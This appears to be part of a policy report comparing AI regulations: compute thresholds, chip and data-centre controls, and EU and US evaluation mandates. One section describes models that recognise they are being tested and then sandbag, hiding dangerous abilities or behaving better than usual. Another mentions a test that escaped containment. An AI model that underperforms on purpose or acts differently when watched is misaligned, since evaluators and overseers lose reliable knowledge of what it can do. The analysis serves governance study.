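The weights a and b reflect how much each kind of computation adds to ability. If they were equal, using ten times as much computation per answer would make up for ten times less training. This measure would track ability better, but the developer cannot report a single figure for computation per answer before release, because users choose how long a model works and one customer may use a thousand times as much as another.

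Open-weight models also weaken thresholds, because a law may cover the original developer but nobody can recall the copies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an earlier paper by Ansari, notes that fine-tuning a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it. Someone who downloads a model can therefore change its behaviour, and may remove its safeguards, without a large data centre. These models can be very capable. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish, came second only to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work when it launched.

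### Customer checks by cloud companies

Some researchers want cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, to verify who their customers are, as banks must. Ansari discusses one version of this rule that would apply to the few customers who rent enough chips to train an advanced model, and another that would apply to the many who use rented computers to run models.

Checks on customers who rent computing power for large training runs would make it harder to build a dangerous model in secret. They would do almost nothing about present harms, because a fraudster or the maker of a fake-nude app needs only a few chips or a good home computer. Checks on people who rent machines to run models could do more about these harms, because rental records might help the police trace a scam or help a company like Hugging Face find out whose agents are attacking it.

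The wider version would also intrude more on privacy. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries reveals far more about people than monitoring training runs does. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and suicidal thoughts. A law could limit this intrusion by requiring cloud companies to verify identities and keep billing records without reading what customers type, though it would detect less misuse.

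Strict identity checks could also exclude small developers and people without accepted documents. The checks would give more power to cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft, which sell AI models themselves and could learn about a competitor's plans or refuse its business. None of these checks would affect people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

### Export controls

Export controls limit which countries can buy advanced chips. They could reduce catastrophic risk by keeping the most powerful systems away from governments or companies that would use them recklessly. They probably have little effect on present harms. Mass surveillance might be more expensive for a government without advanced chips, but facial recognition and benefit scoring do not need them.

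The controls may also speed up the efficiency gains that undermine thresholds. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites technical commentary that attributes the low cost of DeepSeek R1 partly to engineers working around American export controls. Every developer wants lower costs, so DeepSeek might have pursued efficiency anyway, and the commentary is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

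Governments could instead use chips to reward safe behaviour. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a scheme to regulate frontier AI. A country would then have a reason to adopt safety rules, not just to design its own chips.

The most ambitious plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments intervene. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that countries build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, including controls on specialised chips. The researchers judge that this would leave a low risk of losing control of AI, but a medium risk of "lock-in", such as a lasting authoritarian regime. They expect high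 risks of war, lock-in and loss of control if the United States instead races ahead and tries to control AI development alone. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, but they show why it matters who controls the chips. People in excluded countries would also lose access to useful systems, including for medicine and research.

### On-chip mechanisms

Manufacturers could build controls into chips. A chip might report its location, keep a tamper-resistant record of how much computation it has done, or work in a large cluster only with a licence. Inspectors could then check compliance with a treaty or export rule without relying completely on the chip's owner.

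On-chip mechanisms would add almost nothing against present harms, because a chip's count of operations does not reveal whether a hiring tool discriminates or a chatbot is encouraging self-harm. They would also take effect slowly, because chips already in use would lack them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes efficiency gains as a threat to compute-based governance in general, because a licensing requirement for large clusters would not stop a developer who needed only a small cluster.

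The strongest chip controls would also do the most harm if misused. Anyone who could switch off chips remotely, including a hacker who stole the keys, could disable a hospital's systems or a political opponent's. A chip that only reported the size of a training run would be much safer, but would leave enforcement to the courts.

### Limits on building data centres

Data centres make compute a local political issue because they use land, water and a great deal of electricity. American lawmakers introduced almost 400 bills about them in the year to August 2026 (Bernard 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*). By the end of July, legislatures had adopted 47 measures from their 2026 sessions, 16 of which imposed new rules on data centres. Fear of AI motivates some local activists, but Bernard found almost no sign of it in the state bills.

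New York went furthest on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide pause on new "hyperscale" data centres, for up to a year. The pause covers proposed sites able to draw at least 50 megawatts, unless the state had already accepted certain permit applications as complete (Randolph, 2026, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*). The order responds to concerns about energy demand, water, air quality and noise, according to ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies. New York had four such data centres operating and applications for 39 more.

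Many people think New York's data centre moratorium is too weak, and a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Governor Hochul in early December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). Other states have found such limits harder to pass. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium in April. In Illinois, negotiations over a bill on water, energy and costs had stalled by December, and the bill's last chance was a short session in January (Gopal, 2026, *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*).

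Only the federal proposal combines the local complaints with catastrophic risk. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate in March 2026. The bill cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, as well as the electricity demand of a data centre in Louisiana. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version. In a statement from her office, she mentions both higher electricity bills and the "existential harm" of AI.

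The bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that do the following:

- require federal approval of AI products before release, to protect health, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity";
- prevent job losses from AI and share its profits with the public;
- ensure that new data centres do not raise household electricity bills or harm the environment, and that local communities can reject them.

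Federal approval would probably do more than the pause to reduce present harms from AI products, because existing data centres could still train and run dangerous models during the pause. The pause is mainly a way to pressure Congress to act, but PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber.

### Pollution from on-site turbines

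Connecting a large data centre to the electricity grid can take years, so some companies generate their own power with gas turbines. The best-studied case is Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Its turbines stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators exempted them from the usual permits by treating them as temporary mobile equipment.

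*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide around the turbines. It compared each hour from April to July 2026 with the same hour and day in the two previous years, and subtracted the change in similar areas 10 to 20 kilometres away. Nitrogen dioxide near the turbines had risen by about half, the most unusual increase among 656 American urban locations in any year since 2020. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and it extended downwind. About 116,000 people lived in the affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee and 76% Black.

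The researchers then used the kind of model chain behind estimates of climate co-benefits. They calculated that the turbines' nitrogen oxides cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, which they valued at $49 million. More than 80% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi. Health data from a more recent study would nearly double the estimate, which also leaves out ozone, childhood asthma and the turbines' direct particle emissions. The satellite measurements are therefore much firmer evidence than the estimate of deaths.

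By contrast, Jia, Titu and Batbaatar's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* estimated that turbines at Colossus 1, the company's earlier Memphis data centre, raised fine particles nearby by about 1%, and found no significant change in satellite measurements. The studies are compatible because they cover different sites and mostly different pollutants. The Colossus 1 estimate also relies on emissions that the company reported. It is still a reason not to assume that every data centre with turbines will pollute as much as Colossus 2.

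Moving the data centre from the Southaven turbines to grid power might save few lives. For each unit of electricity, the turbines' nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much harm as those from the regional grid. But the grid includes coal plants, which also emit sulphur dioxide and particles. When Qiang and colleagues counted those pollutants as well, the turbines and the grid did about equal harm.

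Cleaner turbines would save more lives. Selective catalytic reduction equipment removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Turbines without it produced 78% of the site's electricity but 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Fitting it to those turbines would prevent about 88% of the deaths and make the turbines less harmful than grid electricity.

Over 30 years, the device's health benefits would be worth about 1.5 times its cost on a new turbine, but over one year they would be worth only 18% of it. Mississippi would not recover the cost even over 30 years if it counted only the benefits to its own residents. Qiang and colleagues therefore want emission standards to apply to a turbine wherever it goes.

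The civil rights group NAACP also sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case because the turbines help power Grok, an AI model the Pentagon says it depends on, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Earthjustice, an environmental law group involved in the case, reports that the court denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case in October.

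### When building moves elsewhere

A company that cannot build in New York can build in another state. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. A pause in New York barely affects the national supply of compute. It protects New Yorkers from the noise and water use of new data centres, but may move those problems to people with less political influence. If the new site relies on dirtier electricity, total pollution could rise.

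A local rule can do little about pollution from across a state line. The permit for Colossus 1 in Memphis requires its turbines to have the catalytic device, but Mississippi did not require it for the turbines in Southaven that serve Colossus 2. Much of their pollution drifted into Memphis, so the city could not protect its residents by regulating only its own side of the line. There is no proof that the company chose Mississippi for its weaker rules.

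If other states follow New York, companies will have fewer states to build in. Long and Webb (2026) report in *'I wouldn't call it panic'* that AI advocates fear this will happen. A national moratorium would stop companies moving between states, but they could still build abroad. The Senate bill is meant to prevent this by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, but foreign chipmakers and the chips already overseas would limit the ban's effect.

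A moratorium would also make existing data centres more valuable. Their owners could charge more, and new competitors would struggle to get computing power. It would treat a data centre that serves hospitals the same as one that trains a dangerous model. Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments still need to hold companies accountable for what they do.

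### Verdict

Training thresholds, combined with duties to test and report, probably reduce catastrophic risk. The American threshold does little to reduce present harms. The EU's lower threshold could reduce harm from large chatbots, but not from hiring tools, benefit scoring or fake-nude apps. Both thresholds will become less effective over time unless regulators can also cover models based on criteria other than training computation.

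It is too early to judge customer checks. Checks on large training runs would probably reduce only catastrophic risk. Extending them to everyone who runs a model might reduce present harms as well, but the loss of privacy could outweigh the gain in safety.

Nobody can yet judge whether export controls reduce catastrophic risk overall, because they slow some developers while encouraging efficiency and rivalry. On-chip mechanisms are also unproven. Neither is likely to reduce present harms much, and both could concentrate power among those who control the chips.

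New York's pause reduces only present harms and may move some of them to other states. A federal moratorium would slow American developers but might shift development to countries with weaker safeguards, so its effect on catastrophic risk is impossible to judge. Requiring catalytic controls on every large gas turbine would reduce present harms with less disruption than a construction ban, but would not affect catastrophic risk.

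## Evaluation mandates: what the EU and US states require developers to test

Training computation can identify the models that deserve scrutiny, but finding out what a model does requires testing it. The EU requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them. California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. None of these rules for frontier models requires developers to test for discrimination.

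### The EU's four compulsory risks

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red teaming. The European Commission's *Recital 114* says they should do this especially before a model first goes on the market.

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, but the harm can be to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Large-scale discrimination by a frontier model could therefore qualify.

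Most developers follow a narrower document, the Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must show that they meet the duty another way.

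The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- the model helps people to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model;
- the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- the model enables harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

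Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code lists examples for them to consider, including discrimination, risks to mental health and privacy, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. But a developer has to test for one of these only if it concludes that the risk is systemic. Small models discriminate too, so a developer could argue that discrimination is not a systemic risk because it is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

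Among the risks the Code requires developers to test for, manipulation is the closest to a present harm. Testers who hold long conversations with a model to see whether it can change people's political beliefs might also notice that it encourages delusions, but the Code does not require them to look for that.

### What the state laws leave to developers

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The Illinois text is almost the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as similar enough to form a national standard in practice, although the Illinois framework requirement does not begin until January 2028.

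The Illinois Act requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. The summary must include the results and the role of outside evaluators. The Act doesn't specify any tests, leaving developers to choose them and decide which results would be alarming. California's bill once defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but lawmakers folded that definition into the one for catastrophic risk, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

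That definition also excludes most present harms from the frameworks. Fraud, for instance, counts only if a model commits it without meaningful human supervision and a single incident could cause catastrophic harm. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts New York's law with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

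| Subject of testing | EU Code of Practice | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Compulsory | Developer must describe its assessment |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Developer must describe its assessment |
| Cyberattacks | Compulsory | Developer must describe its assessment |
| Manipulation of large populations | Compulsory | Absent |
| Discrimination by the model | Optional | Absent |
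| Leaks of personal data | Optional | Absent |
| Harm to users' mental health | Optional | Absent |
| Sexual images of children or without consent | Optional | Absent |
| Fraud | Not named | Only on a catastrophic scale |
| Bias in a finished hiring tool | Absent, but the EU's high-risk rules will apply | Absent |

"Optional" in the table means that signatories must consider the subject but may decide not to test it.

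### Grades for the companies' frameworks

State laws that enforce a company's own framework depend heavily on what the company promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

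All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, or promised only that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. Their plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research still to be done.

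These grades measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring also involved judgment, and the standard came from earlier work led by one of the graders. Whatever the right grades are, the vagueness of the commitments is a legal problem. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly what counts as a violation. The law may encourage vague promises, because it is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to run a specific test than a promise to test "as appropriate".

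Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. The Illinois Act addresses this by requiring developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. This will let the public see when a developer weakens its commitments, but it won't prevent the developer from doing so.

### Testing whether a model helps novices make a virus

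The Code specifies how developers should use test results to make decisions. A developer begins with a scenario, such as an untrained person using the model to make a dangerous virus. The developer then defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do. They must be at least as good at this as the attackers in the scenario, and they should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is no more dangerous than one already judged safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

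The developer uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It adds a safety margin for test errors and for safeguards that might fail. If the risk is still acceptable, it may release the model. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

Many biology tests for AI models consist of written questions, and the best models now outscore experts on several of them. But someone who gets a correct answer from a chatbot may still be unable to keep cells alive in a dish. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore tested people in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 adults with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

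The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received goals but no instructions and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

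The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at these tasks.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed at a task without AI, about 14 would succeed with it, though the number could be anywhere from 7 to 26.

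The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it does not rule out a smaller effect that would still be worrying.

Hong and colleagues also found reasons why high scores on written tests might not carry over to the laboratory. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices could not always spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine.

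The trial did not test obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or carrying out the whole process, all of which a real attacker would have to do. An attacker might also be more skilled, or more practised at using AI. Most importantly, current models are much more capable than those of mid-2025, so the result does not show that they are safe. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

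Suppose a developer using this evidence had a framework that called for extra safeguards if a model doubled novices' success rate. The estimate of 1.42 is below that threshold, but the plausible range extends above it. A developer that looked only at the estimate would release the model without the extra safeguards, while one that applied the Code's safety margin would add them or run a larger trial first.

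### Testing a model for bias

A bias test checks whether a model treats people differently. For example, a tester might submit each of 1,000 CVs to a model twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and ask whether an employer should interview the applicant. If the model recommends interviewing 520 of the men and 470 of the women, the gap of five percentage points must come from the names or from random variation in the model's answers, because the CVs are otherwise identical.

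The tester must then decide whether the gap is acceptable. The impact ratio used in New York City's audits would be 470 ÷ 520, or 0.90, above the four-fifths rule of thumb. But the gap may change with the employer's cut-off score, as in those audits, and with the instructions the employer gives the model.

For this reason, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, treat tests of a general model as a useful warning about bias, but not as a measure of discrimination in a particular product. Their study covers seven social impacts, including bias, unequal performance (such as more mistakes in some dialects), and privacy, which testers can check by trying to make a model repeat personal data from its training.

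Passing a bias test reveals almost nothing about whether a model is dangerous, since a model that treats men and women identically could still give both excellent help with a pathogen. Likewise, a model's failure to help novices in a laboratory doesn't show that it would judge CVs fairly.

The tests also need different conditions. Testers remove a model's safeguards and try to draw out its full capabilities to find out what it could do for an attacker. To learn how it treats ordinary users, they need to send many typical requests to the version those users get, with its normal safeguards and instructions. The remedies are separate too, because a filter that blocks questions about viruses doesn't change how a model ranks CVs.

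### Whether dangerous-capability tests crowd out bias tests

Developers have limited staff and time, so a legal duty to test for weapons could lead them to test less for bias. Reuel and colleagues provide the best evidence on what developers report about social impacts. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored each from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand what the testers did. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64.

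Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study, and reporting by Google and Anthropic declined similarly. The trend is uneven, however. Average scores for bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rose to 1.09 in the third, although each quarter includes a different mix of companies.

These figures do not show that dangerous-capability tests caused the decline. Reuel and colleagues left out tests for weapons and similar dangers, so they could not check whether reporting on those tests rose as other reporting fell. Reporting on environmental impact dropped after the third quarter of 2023, nearly two years before the EU's evaluation duty took effect. The study also measured how much developers disclosed, which may differ from how much they tested.

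The researchers' interviews with developers suggest other causes. One participant called bias "not a priority right now" and mentioned the political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Offensive content received the most attention of the seven subjects, apparently because it can embarrass a company and is easier to measure. One interviewee said that many evaluations happen only if they help sell the product, if they affect business results or "if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are only suggestive evidence, but they fit the pattern in the reports.

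The British and US governments have openly narrowed their own testing. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which focuses on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These decisions directed public expertise towards security and national competitiveness. They are evidence that political priorities can lead governments to drop bias testing, but not that a mandate to test for catastrophic risks has that effect by itself.

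### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere. An AI model may work out that it is being tested without its developer programming it to. It could then hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than usual.

The Code treats deliberate underperformance by a model that detects an evaluation as a danger in its own right, and includes it in its definition of deception. Developers must use methods that reduce this risk and must test the model with the tools and in the setting in which people will use it. Testers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a test, although that reasoning may omit some of what affects its behaviour.

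Hidden abilities are somewhat easier to detect than good behaviour that a model shows only during tests. If a model seems bad at biology, testers can train it further on biology tasks and see whether its score jumps. They can't use this method to find out how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager, because further training would change the behaviour they want to observe. Tests for loss of control and for present harms are therefore both less reliable if a model can distinguish tests from real use. For example, a chatbot might respond carefully to an obviously staged message about suicide but badly to a real one that arrives after weeks of conversation.

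Monitoring after release can reveal some of these differences. The Code requires developers to watch how their models behave in use and to give independent evaluators free access to them. It also forbids retaliation against evaluators who follow its rules. These duties concern systemic risks, but an evaluator with access to a model could also examine present harms if the terms allowed.

### Tests that cause harm

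Realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise, but they can put outsiders at risk. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began with a security test. The tests that matter most for catastrophic risk require powerful models with few safeguards, so a mandate for more of them could increase the risk of accidents unless it also requires containment. The Code asks developers to isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out, but this is part of its rules on protecting model weights. A rule written for tests would require developers to block access to real networks by default and to have someone watching who could stop the test.

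Biology tests carry a different danger, because participants or readers can learn something harmful from them. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus and had experts in biosecurity and virology assess the risks of publishing the results. Bias tests rarely endanger anyone, but poor ones can mislead. Reuel and colleagues warn that a test with only two genders ignores non-binary people, and that an average score can hide harm to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

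### Broad mandates or narrow ones

Supporters of a broad mandate can argue from the interviews that if companies neglect bias tests because nobody requires them, a requirement should produce more. Only developers can provide some information, such as where training data came from and how companies treat the workers who label it. Only 8% of developers' reports covered those workers at all. Developers of frontier models already prepare a safety report for the AI Office, so adding a chapter on harm to users would not require a new institution.

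A broad mandate would also prevent misleading reassurance. A company could now announce that its model had passed every evaluation required by law, even though none of them tested how the model treats users in distress.

The argument for a narrow mandate is that good tests are expensive and few people can run them. The laboratory trial took eight weeks and did not give a clear answer. If lawmakers added ten more subjects for every release, developers might comply by running quick automated tests on every subject. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to report more could lead to superficial compliance and burden small developers most.

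The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, and want the Commission to apply the chapter's duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They also called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its state evaluation system, which would also need more experts if it had to check many more subjects.

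Lawmakers could reconcile much of this by assigning each test to whoever controls the source of the harm. A frontier developer controls how its chatbot responds to suicidal users and whether its model leaks personal data, so it should have to test both thoroughly. An employer and its software supplier control how a hiring tool ranks applicants, so they should test the finished tool. Frontier developers would then have only a few more subjects to test, leaving time to test in depth for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each new test would need a threshold beyond which a fix is required, because otherwise a developer could publish a bad result and release the model anyway.

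### Verdict

The EU's evaluation duty probably reduces catastrophic risk because it ties tests for the worst dangers to the decision to release a model. Developers have fixed problems that government testers found before release, which supports this explanation. How much the duty adds is uncertain, since large developers already ran many such tests voluntarily and the Commission has been able to enforce it only since August 2026. Its effect on present harms is not yet clear because it depends on whether developers choose to test the optional subjects.

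The state laws' framework duties address only catastrophic risk. They probably reduce it less than the EU's duty does, because they let each developer choose its own tests and thresholds. There is no good evidence that either approach has made developers test less for present harms.

A mandate that added thorough tests for suicide-related responses and privacy leaks would probably reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk, as long as developers had to act on the results and contain their most dangerous tests. It would do little for people treated unfairly by a hiring tool or a benefits system, because protecting them requires testing those systems in use.

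## How the five measures compare

No AI law has yet clearly reduced both present harms and catastrophic risk. The table gives short answers to the five questions for each measure.

| Measure | Causal step | Legal scope | Baseline | Side effects | Observed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A known fault causes harm again | California and New York: mainly physical injury and catastrophe. EU: also violations of rights | Voluntary disclosure, journalism and open databases | Fear of lawsuits, leaks of unfixed flaws | The EU's AI Office asked for more than two developers had volunteered |
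| Audits | A fault goes unnoticed inside a company | New York City: hiring tools. Illinois: large frontier developers | Companies' own checks and published frameworks | False assurance, leaks | New York City: few published audits, no evidence of fairer hiring. Illinois: none until 2028 |
| Liability | A company takes too little care | Most products that injure someone, but often not discrimination | Reputation and regulators | Secrecy, overcautious design | Character.AI restricted minors while families were suing it |
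| Compute oversight | A developer trains a powerful model | Models above 10^25 operations (EU) or 10^26 (three US states) | Voluntary safety work by the same developers | More power for chip owners, building moves elsewhere | Thresholds cover most frontier models, with unknown effects on safety |
| Evaluation mandates | A developer releases a dangerous model | EU: four compulsory risks. US states: catastrophic risk | Tests that developers already ran | Accidents during tests | Developers fixed faults that government testers found |

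The verdicts apply to particular laws, so one measure can have several:

- Reduces both risks: no existing law. Four proposals probably would, namely wider reporting duties, audits of whole frontier developers, Weil's punitive damages, and evaluation mandates that include harm to users.
- Reduces one risk only: training thresholds and the US states' framework duties reduce catastrophic risk. Lawsuits over chatbot injuries and New York's pause on data centres reduce present harms.
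- Reduces one risk while worsening the other: no existing law, on the evidence so far.
- Cannot yet be judged: the reporting laws, both audit laws, the state suits over OpenAI's agents, the EU's product liability directive, customer checks and chip controls.

The EU's evaluation duty falls between two of these groups. It probably reduces catastrophic risk, but its effect on present harms depends on which optional tests developers run.

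The lack of a proven trade-off is only mildly reassuring. European governments promoted diesel cars for years before researchers estimated how many people the exhaust was killing, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for any AI law. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that how well current measures prevent harm is often uncertain and varies over time and between uses.

### Legal scope and mechanism

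Reporting, audits and evaluations can address either present harms or catastrophic risk, but current laws often limit them to one. For example, California's definition of an incident leaves out most present harms, and Illinois limits its audits to catastrophic risk. In these cases, lawmakers could cover more present harms by amending a definition.

Rules for frontier developers cannot control how employers and public agencies choose to use AI tools, even if the rules define harm more widely.

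Liability already has broad reach, since consumer protection law lets Iowa sue OpenAI over both children's safety and autonomous agents. But the threat of damages deters catastrophes too weakly because no company could pay for one, and extending liability to more products would not change that.

Compute oversight also cannot identify models that treat people unfairly, even if lawmakers widen its scope, because the amount of computation used to train a model does not indicate how fair it is.

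### Information, incentives and capacity

Reporting, audits and evaluations mainly produce information, which prevents harm only if someone acts on it. New York City's law requires employers to publish impact ratios but lets them keep using a tool whatever those ratios are. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by tying the decision to release a model to its test results.

Developers now disclose less about their models to the public. The average disclosure score in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* (2026). The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in 2025 and California's SB 53 in January 2026, so the new laws had had little time to reverse the fall. Developers may also tell regulators things they do not publish, which would help with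 enforcement but would not help a family choose a safe chatbot.

Liability gives a company that expects to pay for injuries a reason to look for faults that no regulator has thought of. Chip controls and limits on data centres make some systems harder to build, regardless of the developer's incentives. They could therefore work against a reckless developer that would ignore a bad test result, but they also affect developers whose systems would have been safe.

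Training thresholds do none of these things by themselves. They determine which developers other duties apply to, so their value depends on those duties.

### Measures that need one another

An evaluation mandate needs a way to choose which models to test, and a compute threshold provides a rough one. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests properly, and an incident report can reveal a danger that the tests missed. Plaintiffs can use the findings to show that a developer knew about a fault or ignored accepted precautions. This evidence matters most in negligence cases, because courts need some standard of reasonable care.

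Illinois has left a gap in this sequence, because its auditors do not have to check whether a developer reported every incident.

Hiring software needs a different sequence of measures, starting with a reliable list of the employers that use it. New York City lacks such a list. A register of covered tools might provide one, which a compute threshold cannot do, and would give auditors and the city's department a place to start.

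Measures can also conflict. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach before any authority required it to, and California later sued over the incident. The suit may push developers to improve containment, but it may also make them slower to disclose the next failure. A safe harbour that left victims free to sue would reduce this conflict but not remove it. Evaluations can also cause incidents that all the other measures then have to address, as the breach began during a test.

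Researchers have only begun to study such interactions. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, lists 831 suggested actions drawn from 13 documents. Testing and auditing was the most common type, with 127 actions. For many of the 831, the documents don't specify which risk the action is meant to reduce. The paper suggests studying how the actions of different organisations reinforce, replace or undermine one another.

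### What experts expected in 2024

Before most of these laws existed, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts which measures would work for their paper *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They invited 303 people, and 76 took part. About 80% of these worked in universities or non-profit organisations and 8% in industry. The participants rated 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; and harmful bias.

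Most of the experts agreed that three measures would be effective against all four risks. Depending on the risk, agreement ranged from 70% to 91% for incident reporting and security information sharing, from 62% to 87% for independent audits before release, and from 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release. Audits received their lowest rating for democratic processes.

The figures for CBRN risks and bias come closest to comparing catastrophic risk with a present harm:

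| Measure in the survey | Effective against CBRN risks | Effective against bias |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing security information | 91% | 70% |
| Independent audits before release | 87% | 79% |
| Risk assessments before release | 86% | 78% |
| Limits on models' capabilities | 75% | 33% |
| Identity checks on customers | 70% | 39% |
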